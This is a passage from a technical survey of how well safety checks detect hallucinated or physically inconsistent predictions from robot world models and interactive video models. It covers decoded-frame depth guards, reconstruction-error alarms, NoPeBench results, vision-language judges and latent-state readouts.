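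P(D) = (9 − D) / 4.5, for D between 4.5 and 9.

The best possible observer correctly tells decoded pictures from real ones with probability 1/2 + d/2. This observer always recognizes the blurry picture as decoded but does no better than chance on the sharp one. Later work, surveyed in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026), adds the number of bits in a compressed code as a third quantity.

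The tradeoff disappears when Y determines X. If the latent state determines the position of the box, the decoded image can be both sharp and accurate. But a single sharp image looks the same whether the latent state determined the position or the decoder picked it at random, so it doesn't show the uncertainty that was visible in the two faint boxes.

### Drawing ten samples

When the box is really on the left, a check on one sharp picture wrongly passes the left path half the time. Engineers can reduce this error by decoding ten samples and requiring the path to be clear in all of them. If the samples are independent, all ten miss the box with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. But the check also rejects the left path in 1,023 of 1,024 cases when the box is on the right. It rejects the right path just as often, so the robot will almost always stay where it is.

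But the samples may not be independent. A deterministic decoder given the same latent state ten times produces the same image ten times. Ten frames from one rollout are not independent either, because a consistent model that puts the box on the right at step one will keep it there. All samples also share one starting latent and one set of network weights, so they share errors. Suppose that in one situation out of ten the model wrongly puts the box on the right in every sample, and that in the other nine the samples are independent. The probability that all ten samples miss the box is then 0.1 + 0.9/1024, or about 10%, which is roughly a hundred times higher than if the samples were always independent.

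### Plausible pictures from unfamiliar latents

In the cases so far, the decoder has produced pictures of situations that are possible given the latent state. It can also receive a latent state unlike any in its training data. Because a decoder is trained to output pictures like those in its training set, it often assembles a picture from familiar parts, so the result may still look normal.

Hansen and Wang attribute the wrong walls in their maze example to the encoder and decoder, which together map an unfamiliar scene to the nearest familiar one. Their model reconstructed pictures at 38.3 dB on ten tasks from the training set, but on ten new tasks it reached 17.3 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 14% of the full brightness range. General-purpose encoders and decoders trained on far more data showed almost no such gap.

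Mao and colleagues observed that a VAE decoder duplicated or lost objects when the predicted latents fell outside the range it was trained on. A person can see that a picture with two landers is wrong, but a picture missing an obstacle may look normal. Visible defects are therefore good evidence of an error, but a normal-looking picture is only weak evidence of accuracy.

*RoboPhys-3D* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, supports this on a larger scale. It found that models were substantially better at generating plausible video than at keeping task-relevant objects in the right place, and that they differed much more in locating objects than on most measures of appearance. Part of the gap comes from the benchmark's own 3D reconstruction step, which lowered the localization score in one set of scenes from 2.0 to 0.64 before any world model was involved.

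Good reconstruction of real pictures is weak evidence too. Hansen and Wang fine-tuned their model on the ten new tasks, using 50 recordings per task in which the agent did nothing. Reconstruction rose from about 17 to 35 dB, but planning with that model scored only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for a version with 17 dB reconstructions and no fine-tuning. These scores are noisy because they come from only three episodes per task.

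### Where hallucination concentrates

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. They trained a Dreamer 4-style model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and describe three ways in which it hallucinates:

- **Perceptual hallucination** is a wrong reconstruction of the present picture, as in the maze. It occurs before the model has predicted anything.
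- **Action-marginalized hallucination** is a prediction that hardly depends on the action. A check would then see nearly the same future for braking and for accelerating.
- **Scene-diverging hallucination** is an implausible event during a rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

On four tasks, one sign of hallucination was concentrated in regions that the training data rarely visited, especially near the edge of the visited area. Two interventions support the explanation that sparse data coverage causes hallucination. Sampling every task equally often during further training, instead of every frame, improved rollouts by 0.88 dB on average. Adding 50 recordings of human play per new task brought reconstruction on those tasks to about 37 dB. The evidence comes from simulation, and whether it extends to real robots and much larger models remains open.

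If they are right, a model trained mostly on safe driving would be least reliable for near-collisions, the states where a safety check matters most.

### Unfamiliar objects on a kitchen table

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, traced how such an error in a decoded picture affected a robot's actions. A robot arm in a toy kitchen had to put a green pepper into a pan. A policy trained on human demonstrations proposed several plans, DINO-WM predicted the outcome of each, and a decoder turned the predictions into pictures. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, then looked at four frames per plan, with instructions to reject plans that collided with other objects and pick the best of the rest.

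The world model was trained on 500 recordings that did not include the objects the researchers later added, such as a parcel, a kettle and a pressure cooker. These objects warped or vanished in the model's predictions, usually within four steps. In one case an obstacle disappeared from the predicted frames, and GPT-4o accepted a plan that would have hit it. The added objects also corrupted predictions about familiar things, and in one rollout a pepper disappeared.

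Chen, Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the latent dynamics, which could not accurately predict unfamiliar objects, so errors grew with each step. The decoder was probably not the main cause, because they had fine-tuned it on 80 recordings from the test kitchen that included such objects, while leaving the dynamics unchanged.

Their remedy has four steps:

1. The world model predicts the outcome of a familiar, harmless plan.
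2. GPT-4o compares the first and fifth frames and lists objects that have vanished or changed unnaturally.
3. Other networks remove those objects from the present picture and fill in the background, and the world model predicts again from the edited picture.
4. The system pastes the removed objects back into every predicted frame, using estimated depth to decide what hides what.

Like the mask in JEPA-Shield, the pasted obstacles come from a real picture instead of a predicted latent state, and the method likewise assumes that they do not move. A predicted gripper may pass through a pasted kettle, but the verifier should reject any plan in which this happens.

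| Method | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM predictions, unchanged | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Rejecting predictions too far from the training data | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Removing and re-inserting unfamiliar objects | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Each method had ten trials, so the collision rates represent four collisions versus one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the improvement in success is stronger. Rejecting unfamiliar situations also kept collisions low, but the robot never completed the task.

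The verifier was fairly reliable when the frames were good. On predictions made with the remedy, GPT-4o correctly rejected 94% of unsafe or failed plans, compared with 82% for Llama 4. Even a better verifier could not have detected an obstacle that was missing from the frames.

### Reconstruction error as an alarm

If a model reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, a large reconstruction error can indicate an unfamiliar scene. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues used this error to detect unfamiliar frames in simulated driving with DreamerV3. Their system computes the average absolute difference between each new camera frame and its reconstruction. If the difference is more than five standard deviations above the normal average, the system first tries to clean the frame. If that fails, it discards the frame and continues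 from the model's prediction. When they added glare, jitter and other noise, this method kept driving scores higher than the alternatives they tested.

For agents with several sensors, the signal is instead Bayesian surprise, the divergence between the latent distribution the model predicted for this moment and the one it computes after seeing the new data. The system drops whichever sensors make the surprise unusually large.

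Averaging over pixels again makes small objects hard to detect. If the reconstruction omits the 3 by 3 box, the average absolute error rises by 9/4096, or 0.0022. If the frame's error is otherwise normal, this rise triggers a five-sigma alarm only when the standard deviation of the average error is below 0.00044.

The response to the alarm also matters. Discarding a frame makes sense if the camera is faulty, but an unfamiliar obstacle can also cause a large error. The system would then discard the picture that shows the hazard and rely on a prediction that leaves it out. Zollicoffer and colleagues mention pulling over as a cautious response, which would be safer in both cases.

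This alarm compares a reconstruction with a real picture, which exists only for the present and the past. When a planner checks step ten of a plan, there is no camera frame o₁₀ to compare with D(ẑ₁₀). Alarms for predicted frames have to use substitutes, and Hansen and Wang propose three that need no labels or extra training. One decodes the predicted latent state, encodes the resulting picture and measures how far the result is from the starting point:

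u = ‖ẑ − E(D(ẑ))‖.

A second measure is how much the prediction still changes during the last denoising steps, and a third is how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. All three are divided by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise them.

Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout's error. The signals detected two kinds of failure with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.94, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success (0.5 is chance). For diverging scenes, however, simply measuring motion scored 0.927, while the decode-and-encode signal scored 0.919.

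These results do not show that the signals would detect a missing obstacle. The AUROC values aggregate scores by task, so they indicate which tasks the model handles badly more than which rollout is wrong. The measure of rollout error was PSNR over the whole picture, which barely changes when nine pixels are lost.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) scores each predicted latent state directly. It takes real pairs of successive latents, adds noise to the second, and trains a network to output a vector pointing from the noisy version back towards the real one. For a predicted latent, the vector's length indicates how far the prediction is from the states reachable from the present one. In two navigation environments, this length separated the worse half of predictions from the better half with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69. The network also outputs a separate vector for each image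 patch. These vectors located errors fairly well even 17 steps into a rollout, which could help a check that covers only the robot's path.

Following the arrows to correct a prediction reduced its error by only 6.4% and 3.0%. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that part of the error moves a prediction from one reachable state to another. The result is a valid alternative future, so this kind of corrector cannot detect the error.

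The wrongly placed box is an error of this kind. A latent state for "box on the right" decodes to a picture with the box on the right, and encoding that picture returns the same latent state, so the decode-and-encode signal is zero even if the real box is on the left. Comparing samples reveals the error only if some of them put the box on the left. Otherwise it stays hidden until a real camera frame arrives, and by then the robot may already be on the blocked path. In Hansen and Wang's planning tests, the system carried out 16 actions before planning again.

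## Do collision checks work on physically inconsistent video?

A video model can generate frames that each look realistic but break physics from one frame to the next, most obviously when the camera moves through a wall. Collision checks can work on such video, but the best results so far come from a check that was also given real camera frames showing where the obstacle was.

### Three ways through a wall

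Interactive video models generate video in short chunks while a user or a planner steers the camera. *Non-penetrating World Models* (Dai, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes three failures in these models. In penetration, the camera enters a solid object. In tunnelling, it passes through the object between two frames, as in the earlier thin-wall example. In vanishing, the model erases the object as the camera approaches.

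Suppose a robot with a radius of 25 cm and a camera at its centre moves at 1.2 m/s towards a wall 1.45 m from the camera. The model generates a frame every 0.25 s, and after 0.5 s it replaces the wall with an open corridor.

| Time | Real distance to the wall | Nearest surface ahead in the frame | Clearance the check computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | 1.45 m | 1.45 m | 1.20 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.15 m | 1.15 m | 0.90 m |
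| 0.50 s | 0.85 m | 0.85 m | 0.60 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.55 m | 6.00 m | 5.75 m |
| 1.00 s | 0.25 m | 5.70 m | 5.45 m |

The real robot would touch the wall after one second. The check never computes a clearance below 60 cm, so it returns "safe". The depth estimates are perfect in this example. More frames would not help, and neither would testing the area swept between frames, which catches tunnelling, because the later frames contain no wall. Penetration is easier to detect because, if the model keeps drawing the wall, the computed clearance reaches zero before the camera enters the wall.

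To detect that a wall has vanished from the predicted video, a check has to keep a record of the wall from an earlier frame. JEPA-Shield does this when it tests a whole plan against a mask from the last real image. But obstacles can also disappear for legitimate reasons, such as a pedestrian stepping aside, a door opening, or the camera passing the end of a wall. The frames alone may not show whether the model has predicted such an event or lost the object.

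### Driving six models into obstacles

Benchmarks for interactive video models rarely test this. *WBench* (Dai et al., 2026) reports that the scripted routes lead into a visible obstacle in only 13 of its 158 navigation cases. Under its rubric, the judge scores collisions from 0 to 3 and rates only contacts that actually occur. If the model erases the obstacle, no contact occurs, so the failure may go unscored.

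Dai and colleagues built NoPeBench, a set of 100 test routes that each lead into an obstacle. The obstacle is a wall on 66 routes and an object on the other 34. The routes run through 32 scenes from Unreal Engine, a game engine that provides the exact position of every surface. Each video model receives true frames until between half a second and three seconds before contact. It then receives a command to keep moving forward, sometimes diagonally, for five seconds. Speeds range from 1.2 m/s for walking to 5 m/s for cars. The routes exclude glass, thin poles and moving obstacles.

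The five models that take the command as a camera path penetrated, tunnelled through or erased the obstacle on 77% to 95% of the routes. The sixth, WorldPlay2, which takes key presses, did so on only 11%. However, it often avoided the wall because its camera didn't follow the command, moving backwards on 36% of the routes.

Dai and colleagues also tried a text prompt that named the obstacle, gave its true distance and instructed the camera to stop or slide along it. This changed the violation rates of the five path-driven models by at most five percentage points, and did not always lower them.

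A model that takes a camera path as its command has few ways to respond correctly when the path runs into a wall. The command sets the camera's position, even inside the wall, and the model has to generate a view from there. Dai and colleagues suspect that training videos rarely, if ever, show a wall blocking a command.

Models that take key presses can still produce physically inconsistent video. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui et al., 2026) tested twelve interactive models on collisions, clipping through objects, deformation and gravity. In first-person view, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 scored 61.5 out of 100 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster scored 45.5. All ten open models scored below 8, including Matrix-Game 2.0, which takes key presses directly and scored zero.

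Most of these models show the camera continuing past the wall, so a check cannot rely on seeing the robot stop there. Choosing a model by how closely it follows commands could make this worse. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that correctly stops at a wall scores lower because it strays from the commanded path.

### Measuring a generated path on the true map

To count violations, Dai and colleagues had to estimate the camera's path, because no real camera recorded the generated video. Their evaluator uses VGGT-Ω, a network that estimates the camera's path and the depth in each frame. Its input is 49 frames, covering the last two seconds of true video and the five generated seconds. To set the scale, the evaluator multiplies every distance by the ratio of the path's true length to its estimated length over the two seconds of true video. It then places the path on the engine's map,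 which has cells 5 cm wide.

The evaluator takes eight samples per second and reports penetration when the camera's centre is deeper inside an obstacle than the noise floor for at least two samples in a row. The noise floor is the position error on the true part of the same video, limited to between 0.10 and 0.30 m. A separate rule covers walls so thin that the camera comes out on the other side.

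For tunnelling, the evaluator uses the depth D in the direction of the command. It looks for a jump in which D was at most 0.8 m and, an eighth of a second later, is at least

max(2 m, 3D).

A camera at walking pace advances 15 cm in that time, so the depth should have fallen by 15 cm. The same jump in depth from further away counts as vanishing. An obstacle also counts as vanishing if SAM 2, a network that tracks objects through video, loses it while it should still be in view. Before reporting either failure, the evaluator checks the map to confirm that something solid is there, because depth also jumps when a camera passes the end of a wall.

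The evaluator gave the right verdict on 366 (94%) of 391 engine renders with known outcomes. It recognized 149 of the 152 renders in which the camera passed through an obstacle. Because generated video, unlike engine renders, is often geometrically inconsistent, Dai and colleagues repeated the evaluation of 3,350 generated videos with a second reconstruction network. The two sets of verdicts had a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This agreement is reassuring, but the two networks could make the same mistakes.

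The noise floor makes the violation rates conservative. When the centre of a robot with a 25 cm radius reaches a wall's surface, the robot already overlaps the wall by 25 cm. The evaluator reports penetration only once the overlap reaches 35 to 55 cm. This is precise enough to count cameras that pass through walls, but not to verify the 5 cm clearance in the ceiling-camera example.

A planner could not run this evaluator, because the evaluator needs the true map. A robot in a familiar building may have a map of the walls, but the map won't include a chair that somebody moved this morning. The planner could still run only the jump test, but it would get a false alarm whenever the camera passes the end of a wall.

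### A guard that uses decoded frames

Dai and colleagues also tested a guard that does not need the engine's map. It was a baseline for their own method, NoPeWorld, which detects danger from the model's internal states. Before each new chunk, the guard runs Depth Anything 3, a depth-estimation network, on the true frames from before the hand-off and all frames decoded since, and uses the result to reconstruct the scene. It then sweeps a disc along the commanded path, allowing the command if the disc stays clear of obstacles and stopping the camera otherwise.

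Stopping is an easy way to avoid violations, so Dai and colleagues also score whether the video respects the command. A video scores zero if it contains a violation or if the camera stands still, turns away or goes back. Any other video scores

exp(−(μ² + ν²) / 0.5),

where μ is how far the camera stops short of the obstacle, measured in chunks of travel, and ν is the share of the expected slide along the wall that is missing. A camera that stops one full chunk short of a head-on wall scores e⁻², or 0.14.

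| Model | Violations without guard | Violations with guard | Score without guard | Score with guard | Guard stops early on clear routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 89% | 2% | 5 | 34 | 4% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 86% | 0% | 5 | 38 | 2% |
| Echo-WM | 86% | 2% | 11 | 14 | 6% |
| Evoke-Turbo | 77% | 4% | 8 | 11 | 2% |
| Hy-Nomas | 95% | 50% | 2 | 20 | 0% |
| WorldPlay2 | 11% | 1% | 36 | 31 | 2% |

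The scores in the table are averages, multiplied by 100. The last column comes from 50 additional routes with nothing in the way.

On four of the path-driven models, the guard nearly eliminated violations and rarely stopped the camera without cause. This is good evidence that a check on decoded frames can work, even when the model would otherwise let the camera pass through most walls.

The guard can only stop the camera. In Unreal Engine, a camera that hits a wall at an angle slides along it, as a person can. On the same four models, the guarded videos reproduced only 1% to 4% of that sliding. The guard also stops the camera early, because it allows or blocks a whole chunk at a time. Evoke-Turbo's chunks last 1.5 s, which is 1.8 m of travel at walking pace. On routes where the engine's camera stops at the obstacle, Evoke-Turbo's typically stopped 1.33 m away, compared with 0.59 m for HY-WorldPlay,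 whose chunks last 0.67 s. These early stops explain why Echo-WM and Evoke-Turbo gained so little in the score.

With LingBot-World 2.0, the guard took about 2.2 s to decide on each 0.75 s chunk, split almost evenly between decoding and depth estimation. That is too slow for a moving robot, but most of the time went to generating the video, which took 54 s for one route. The guard added 27% to that.

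### Where the guard fails

Real frames helped the guard substantially. The obstacle was visible at the hand-off, so the reconstructed scene could include it before the model generated anything. The true camera path also provided the scale. A planner that checks a long imagined route has neither advantage for obstacles that first appear in generated frames.

In a second test, Dai and colleagues started each video from a single image that did not come from the engine, with no earlier frames, and the guard had to estimate the scale by assuming that the camera was 1.6 m above the floor. The guard reduced the average violation rate over the six models from 44% to 25% with stationary obstacles and from 22% to 12% with moving ones. Vision-language models judged these videos, so the rates are not directly comparable with those in the table, but the guard clearly left many more violations here.

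The guard depends on the scale because it tests a command given in metres. Suppose it overestimates all distances by 30%, so that a wall 1.0 m away appears to be 1.3 m away. A robot with a 0.25 m radius needs 1.15 m of free space to advance 0.9 m. The guard would allow the command, and the robot would hit the wall.

Another weakness is that the guard tests the commanded path, which can be clear when the path in the video is not. Even with the guard, half of Hy-Nomas's routes ended in a violation, probably because the model moves the camera further than commanded. On the clear routes, without the guard, it covered 99% of the commanded distance, but this measure is capped at 100% and so cannot show overshoot. It scored only 6 out of 100 for finishing near the right place, compared with 91 to 94 for the other path-driven models, and committed violations on 22% of those clear routes.

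A check can avoid this by recovering the camera's path from the video. *Valerant* (Qiao, Wang and Ma, 2026) does this in a system that builds a 3D game map from a single image. At each step, a video model generates five possible futures: going straight ahead, turning left or right and then going forward, and turning left or right on the spot. SLAM software, which estimates a camera's path and surroundings together, reconstructs each future. The system discards any future in which the camera collides, then picks the remaining one that best combines newly explored space with forward progress.

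The path and the walls come from the same reconstruction, so an error that enlarges everything equally cancels out, except when the path or walls are compared with the size of the moving body. Scale errors that grow during the video do not cancel out, and Qiao and colleagues name this drift, along with visual hallucinations, as a cause of unreliable geometry and unsafe decisions.

A wall that disappears from the generated video would also be missing from the SLAM reconstruction. This may do little harm in a game, where only the generated world exists, but a robot that followed a plan through the missing wall would hit the real one.

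### Vision-language models as judges

When no map is available, researchers often show the video to a vision-language model and ask whether anything passed through a solid object. Dai and colleagues compared four such models with three human annotators, none of them an author. A majority of the annotators agreed on whether there was a violation in 269 videos, and they found violations in 44 of those.

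| Judge | Violations missed | Reported violations that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45% | 71% |

The first column is the false safe rate. With only 44 violations, the difference between Claude and GPT-6 is about four videos, but the two open models clearly missed many more violations. The human annotators also sometimes disagreed, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.80 for each pair. On the generated NoPeBench videos, Claude and GPT-6 each had a kappa of 0.81 with the geometric evaluator, which supports both methods.

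The choice of judge can change a benchmark's result. On the same LingBot-World 2.0 videos with stationary obstacles, Claude flagged violations in 72% and Qwen in 41%.

Some published scores are hard to interpret because they combine two evaluation methods. Xu and colleagues applied a geometric test to the reconstructed camera path for first-person videos, but used a judge based on Qwen3-VL-Plus, an earlier Qwen model, for third-person videos, where a character is visible. Three open models scored between 0 and 3.8 on mechanics in first person and between 35 and 41 in third person. We can't tell from these scores whether the models handle a visible character better than a bare camera or the judge is more lenient than the geometric test.

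Dai and colleagues' judges also report only whether a violation occurred, not a clearance in metres that a planner could compare with a required margin.

### Is the model wrong, or the reconstruction?

A geometric check on generated video can report a collision because the video contains one or because the reconstruction is inaccurate. *RoboPhys-3D* separates these two causes by reconstructing generated videos and correct reference videos the same way. It covers 50 simulated robot manipulation tasks, four video models and four reconstruction methods. Its main score, from 0 to 1, averages eight measures that correlate with task success.

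| Videos | No reconstruction | VGGT-Ω | 4DGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Cosmos 3, the best of the four models | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

With 4DGS, the weakest of the reconstruction methods, Cosmos scored 0.55. Comparing this with the original reference score of 0.84 would count errors that the reconstruction introduces even into correct video as the model's errors. But comparing it with the matched score of 0.47 would make Cosmos look better than the correct video. At that quality, the reconstruction has lost too much detail to distinguish a right prediction from a wrong one. Developers could test a collision check the same way by first applying it to recorded video of safe movements, where any collision it reports is an error in the check.

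A video can produce a clean 3D reconstruction and still be wrong. In RoboPhys-3D, scores for 3D consistency were nearly uncorrelated with scores for appearance, the state of the scene and task completion. CogVideoX 1.5 had the highest consistency score, 3.09 out of 4, above the 2.91 of the correct videos. But it scored 0.16 out of 2 for showing objects in the right places, compared with 1.35 for the correct videos.

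One likely reason is that a scene with little movement is easy to reconstruct. The same applies when an object vanishes, because once the model has replaced a wall with a corridor, the corridor can be consistent from every angle.

CogVideoX also had the best collision score, 0.965 out of 1 compared with 0.939 for the correct videos, but only 16.5% of the correct videos' task success. The researchers suggest that its videos contain so little motion that the robot has few opportunities to collide. A planner that selected futures by collision score alone would tend to favour futures in which the robot does nothing.

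RoboPhys-3D counts these collisions in a simulator rather than in the generated frames. A network infers the robot's actions from the generated video, and the simulator executes them in the original scene. This method can detect a collision even if the video model has erased the obstacle, because the obstacle is still in the simulator. Like the NoPeBench evaluator, it requires an accurate copy of the scene. It also depends on how accurately the network infers the actions. When the researchers replayed actions inferred from correct videos, the robot completed the task in 98% of cases with the best of three networks and in 76% with the worst.

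## Is the verdict better read from the decoded output or from the internal state?

Engineers can train a readout to predict "safe" or "unsafe" from the latent state instead of checking a decoded picture. Information theory favours the readout in principle, but experimental results are mixed, because how a checker is trained often matters more than whether it reads the picture or the latent state.

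### What decoding can and cannot add

Let y be the outcome in question, such as whether the robot will hit the post. The mutual information I(y; s) measures how much an ideal observer learns about y from a signal s. The decoder computes its picture from the predicted latent ẑ alone, so a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, applies:

I(y; D(ẑ)) ≤ I(y; ẑ).

An ideal reader of the latent state therefore never does worse than an ideal reader of the picture. This holds even if a diffusion decoder adds random noise, as long as the noise is unrelated to y. The two readers do equally well if the decoder preserves everything in ẑ that bears on y. If the decoder leaves out the post, the picture may contain less information about y than ẑ does.

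A real reader may not be able to use all the information in the latent state, so a decoder can help it without adding any. Suppose the latent state consists of two numbers, the robot's position r and the post's position p along a line, and the two collide if |r − p| is 20 cm or less. A linear readout compares a weighted sum of the two numbers with a threshold. If r − p is equally likely to be anywhere between −50 and 50 cm, whatever the value of r, no linear readout is right more than 70% of the time. It can separate the collisions from the safe positions on one side of the post, but then it misjudges the safe positions on the other side. If a decoder outputs |r − p|, a single threshold on that output is always right.

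Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, uses the term "usable information" for what a given family of readouts can extract from a signal. It is the amount by which access to the signal reduces the prediction error of the best readout in the family. Decoding can increase usable information, as in the example, but it can't increase mutual information.

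The same reasoning applies to the rollout. The dynamics f computes ẑ from the present latent and the planned actions, so ẑ contains no information about the future that they don't. Prediction and decoding help only by making the verdict easier to extract.

The inequality also assumes that both readers start from the same ẑ. A guard that receives real camera frames too has another source of information. And a depth network trained on very many images can detect a wall that a small readout would miss, even if both receive the same pixels.

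### Real frames and shifted predictions

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) compares two kinds of safety evaluator on three camera-controlled systems. A simulated racing car had to stay on the track, a simulated cart-pole had to keep its pole within 6 degrees of vertical, and a small physical racing car, the Donkey Car, had to stay in the right-hand lane. A VAE compressed each picture into 32 numbers. The image evaluator, a small convolutional network, assessed safety from the pictures, while the latent evaluator used those 32 numbers.

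They tested both on real frames and on 500 predictions per system that differed strongly from the training pictures. Their main measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts correct "safe" verdicts, FP false safe verdicts and FN false alarms. The table multiplies it by 100.

| System | Evaluator | F1, real frames | False safe rate, real frames | F1, shifted predictions | False safe rate, shifted predictions |
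|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | image | 99.6 | 0.4% | 63.9 | 52.8% |
| | latent | 98.8 | 2.2% | 65.7 | 30.8% |
| | image, adapted | 97.1 | 0.6% | 81.7 | 7.1% |
| Cart-pole | image | 99.7 | 0.5% | 67.2 | 21.5% |
| | latent | 99.7 | 0.6% | 69.1 | 18.3% |
| | image, adapted | 99.1 | 1.3% | 76.5 | 16.7% |
| Donkey Car | image | 96.2 | 2.7% | 93.0 | 18.3% |
| | latent | 97.2 | 3.1% | 92.2 | 12.0% |
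| | image, adapted | 96.1 | 3.2% | 94.1 | 9.2% |

The unadapted image and latent evaluators perform about equally well on real frames. Their F1 scores are also close on the racing car's shifted predictions, but the image evaluator misjudged 53% of the unsafe cases as safe, compared with 31% for the latent evaluator. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it weights false alarms and false safe verdicts equally.

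Mao and colleagues conclude that latent evaluators outperform image evaluators on both F1 and false safe rate, but their results support only part of this. The latent evaluator had the higher F1 in six of nine comparisons, once by only 0.01 points. These comparisons include a third test set that mixed familiar and unfamiliar predictions. Its false safe rate was lower in all six comparisons on predictions but higher in all three on real frames. The claim therefore holds for false safe verdicts on predicted futures, which matter most to a planner. Mao and colleagues suggest that the VAE makes its latents easier to classify by filtering out pixel noise and arranging them smoothly.

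The adapted evaluator reads pictures too, but adjusts itself to each one. It makes several altered copies of the picture, for example by rotating it, shifting it or changing its contrast, and averages its own probabilities over the copies. It then takes one training step to reduce the entropy of that average,

−p̄ log p̄ − (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄),

where p̄ is the average probability of "safe". This step needs no labels. It pushes the evaluator towards a verdict that is confident and consistent across the copies, whether or not the verdict is correct. On the racing car it reduced the false safe rate from 53% to 7%, well below the latent evaluator's 31%. So the pictures contained enough to catch most of the unsafe cases, and the original image evaluator had failed to extract it.

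Mao and colleagues adapted only the image evaluator, because the method alters images. The table therefore can't show which input is better when both evaluators are adapted. They mention adaptation in latent space as a possible improvement. Adaptation helped much less on the cart-pole, possibly because rotating the image changes the pole's apparent angle, which the rule tests.

People labelled the shifted predictions by hand, so these scores presumably measure agreement with what a person sees in the predicted picture rather than with what the car did afterwards. Mao and colleagues also compared verdicts with the actual outcomes. On the racing car at 180 steps ahead, the predictor with the best F1 score, which forecast latent states and judged them without decoding, still classified 36% of the unsafe outcomes as safe. A network that went directly from past pictures to a verdict missed 54%,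 which shows that an explicit forecast can help even though it adds no information. Since the evaluators missed very few unsafe cases on real frames, most of the remaining errors probably come from the forecast, and a better evaluator would not remove them.

### Reading a collision before the frames exist

Dai and colleagues compared their guard on decoded frames with NoPeWorld, which detects danger from a video model's hidden states. These are the vectors the transformer computes for each patch of video as it removes noise. NoPeWorld leaves the video model unchanged and adds a readout with fewer than two million parameters.

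Before each new chunk of video, the system considers 34 possible motions, including the user's command, a stop, shorter steps and turns of up to 90 degrees. For each motion, the readout predicts the probability that it is safe, its clearance in metres, and how well it matches what the user wanted. The system normally carries out the command if its predicted probability of being safe is above a threshold. Otherwise it picks the closest match to the command among the motions that pass the threshold, and it stops if none pass.

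The training labels come from 729 videos rendered in a game engine. On the engine's true map, Dai and colleagues swept a disc with a radius of 25 cm along each motion and recorded the smallest clearance g. The target for the safety probability is

P = Φ((g − 5 cm) / 3 cm),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. A clearance of 5 cm gives 0.5, 11 cm gives 0.98 and −1 cm gives 0.02. The smooth curve avoids an abrupt jump in the label between motions that differ by a millimetre.

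The system can read the hidden states either when the model has just finished the preceding chunk or during the first denoising pass of the new one. In both cases it reaches a verdict before the model has finished any frame of the new chunk. The videos in the readout comparison were recordings, so later frames could have influenced earlier verdicts. Dai and colleagues tested for this by replacing all frames after a given point, and no earlier verdict changed.

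They then trained readouts on other inputs and compared them on 2,378 states from eight scenes kept out of training. AUROC measures how well the danger score separates unsafe commands from safe ones. Regret is how far the chosen motion's score falls below the best candidate's, where scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher for motions that are safe and close to the command.

| Input to the readout | AUROC | Regret |
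|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, first pass of the new chunk | 0.968 | 0.055 |
| Hidden states, preceding chunk | 0.969 | 0.056 |
| Autoencoder latents, preceding chunk | 0.847 | 0.110 |
| Decoded pixels, preceding chunk | 0.583 | 0.113 |
| Number of the chunk, no picture | 0.79 | 0.126 |

Always obeying the command, which amounts to having no safety system, gives a regret of 0.113. Using the readouts on pixels or on autoencoder latents to choose motions did hardly better. The pixels and autoencoder latents come from the preceding chunk, so the fair comparison is with the hidden states from that chunk. These score 0.969, so timing does not explain the gap.

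The pixel readout's score of 0.583 shows that a small readout trained on 729 videos could not learn to find walls in pixels, so it does not measure what pixels contain. How far the video has progressed is enough to score 0.79, because the camera gets closer to obstacles over time. The autoencoder's encoder could also turn the decoded frames back into roughly the same latents, so a pixel readout that ran the encoder first should score close to 0.85. More importantly, the guard that applied a large pretrained depth network to decoded frames had nearly eliminated violations on most models.

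The gap between hidden states and autoencoder latents is harder to interpret. The transformer keeps a memory of earlier chunks, so its hidden states may encode obstacles that were visible a few seconds ago, while the latents of the preceding chunk lack this history. The gap may therefore come partly from a difference in information and partly from how easily the readout can extract it.

When Dai and colleagues used both methods as guards, neither was always better. With true frames before the hand-off, violations averaged 10% over the six models with the depth guard and 16% with the hidden-state readout on the new chunk. When the video started from a single image, the readout did better, with violations of 19% against the depth guard's 25% for stationary obstacles, and 8% against 12% for moving ones. One possible reason is that the depth guard then relied on a guess at the scene's scale,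 whereas the readout was trained to predict clearance directly from hidden states.

The readout was also much faster. On the model LingBot-World 2.0, reading the preceding chunk's states took 0.09 s per decision, compared with 2.2 s for decoding and depth estimation. Because the readout compares alternatives, it could also steer the camera along a wall instead of only stopping it.

The readout's warning time is short, however. Its AUROC for predicting that a command would become unsafe was about 0.83 one chunk (0.75 s) ahead. Two chunks ahead, it was between 0.64 and 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 achieved by predicting from the chunk number alone. The readout is therefore useful for last-moment intervention, but these results don't show that hidden states could be used to check a plan several seconds long.

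### Do video models "know more than they show"?

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) report in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that the internal states of video diffusion models represent whether an event is physically possible, even though the videos the models generate often violate physics.

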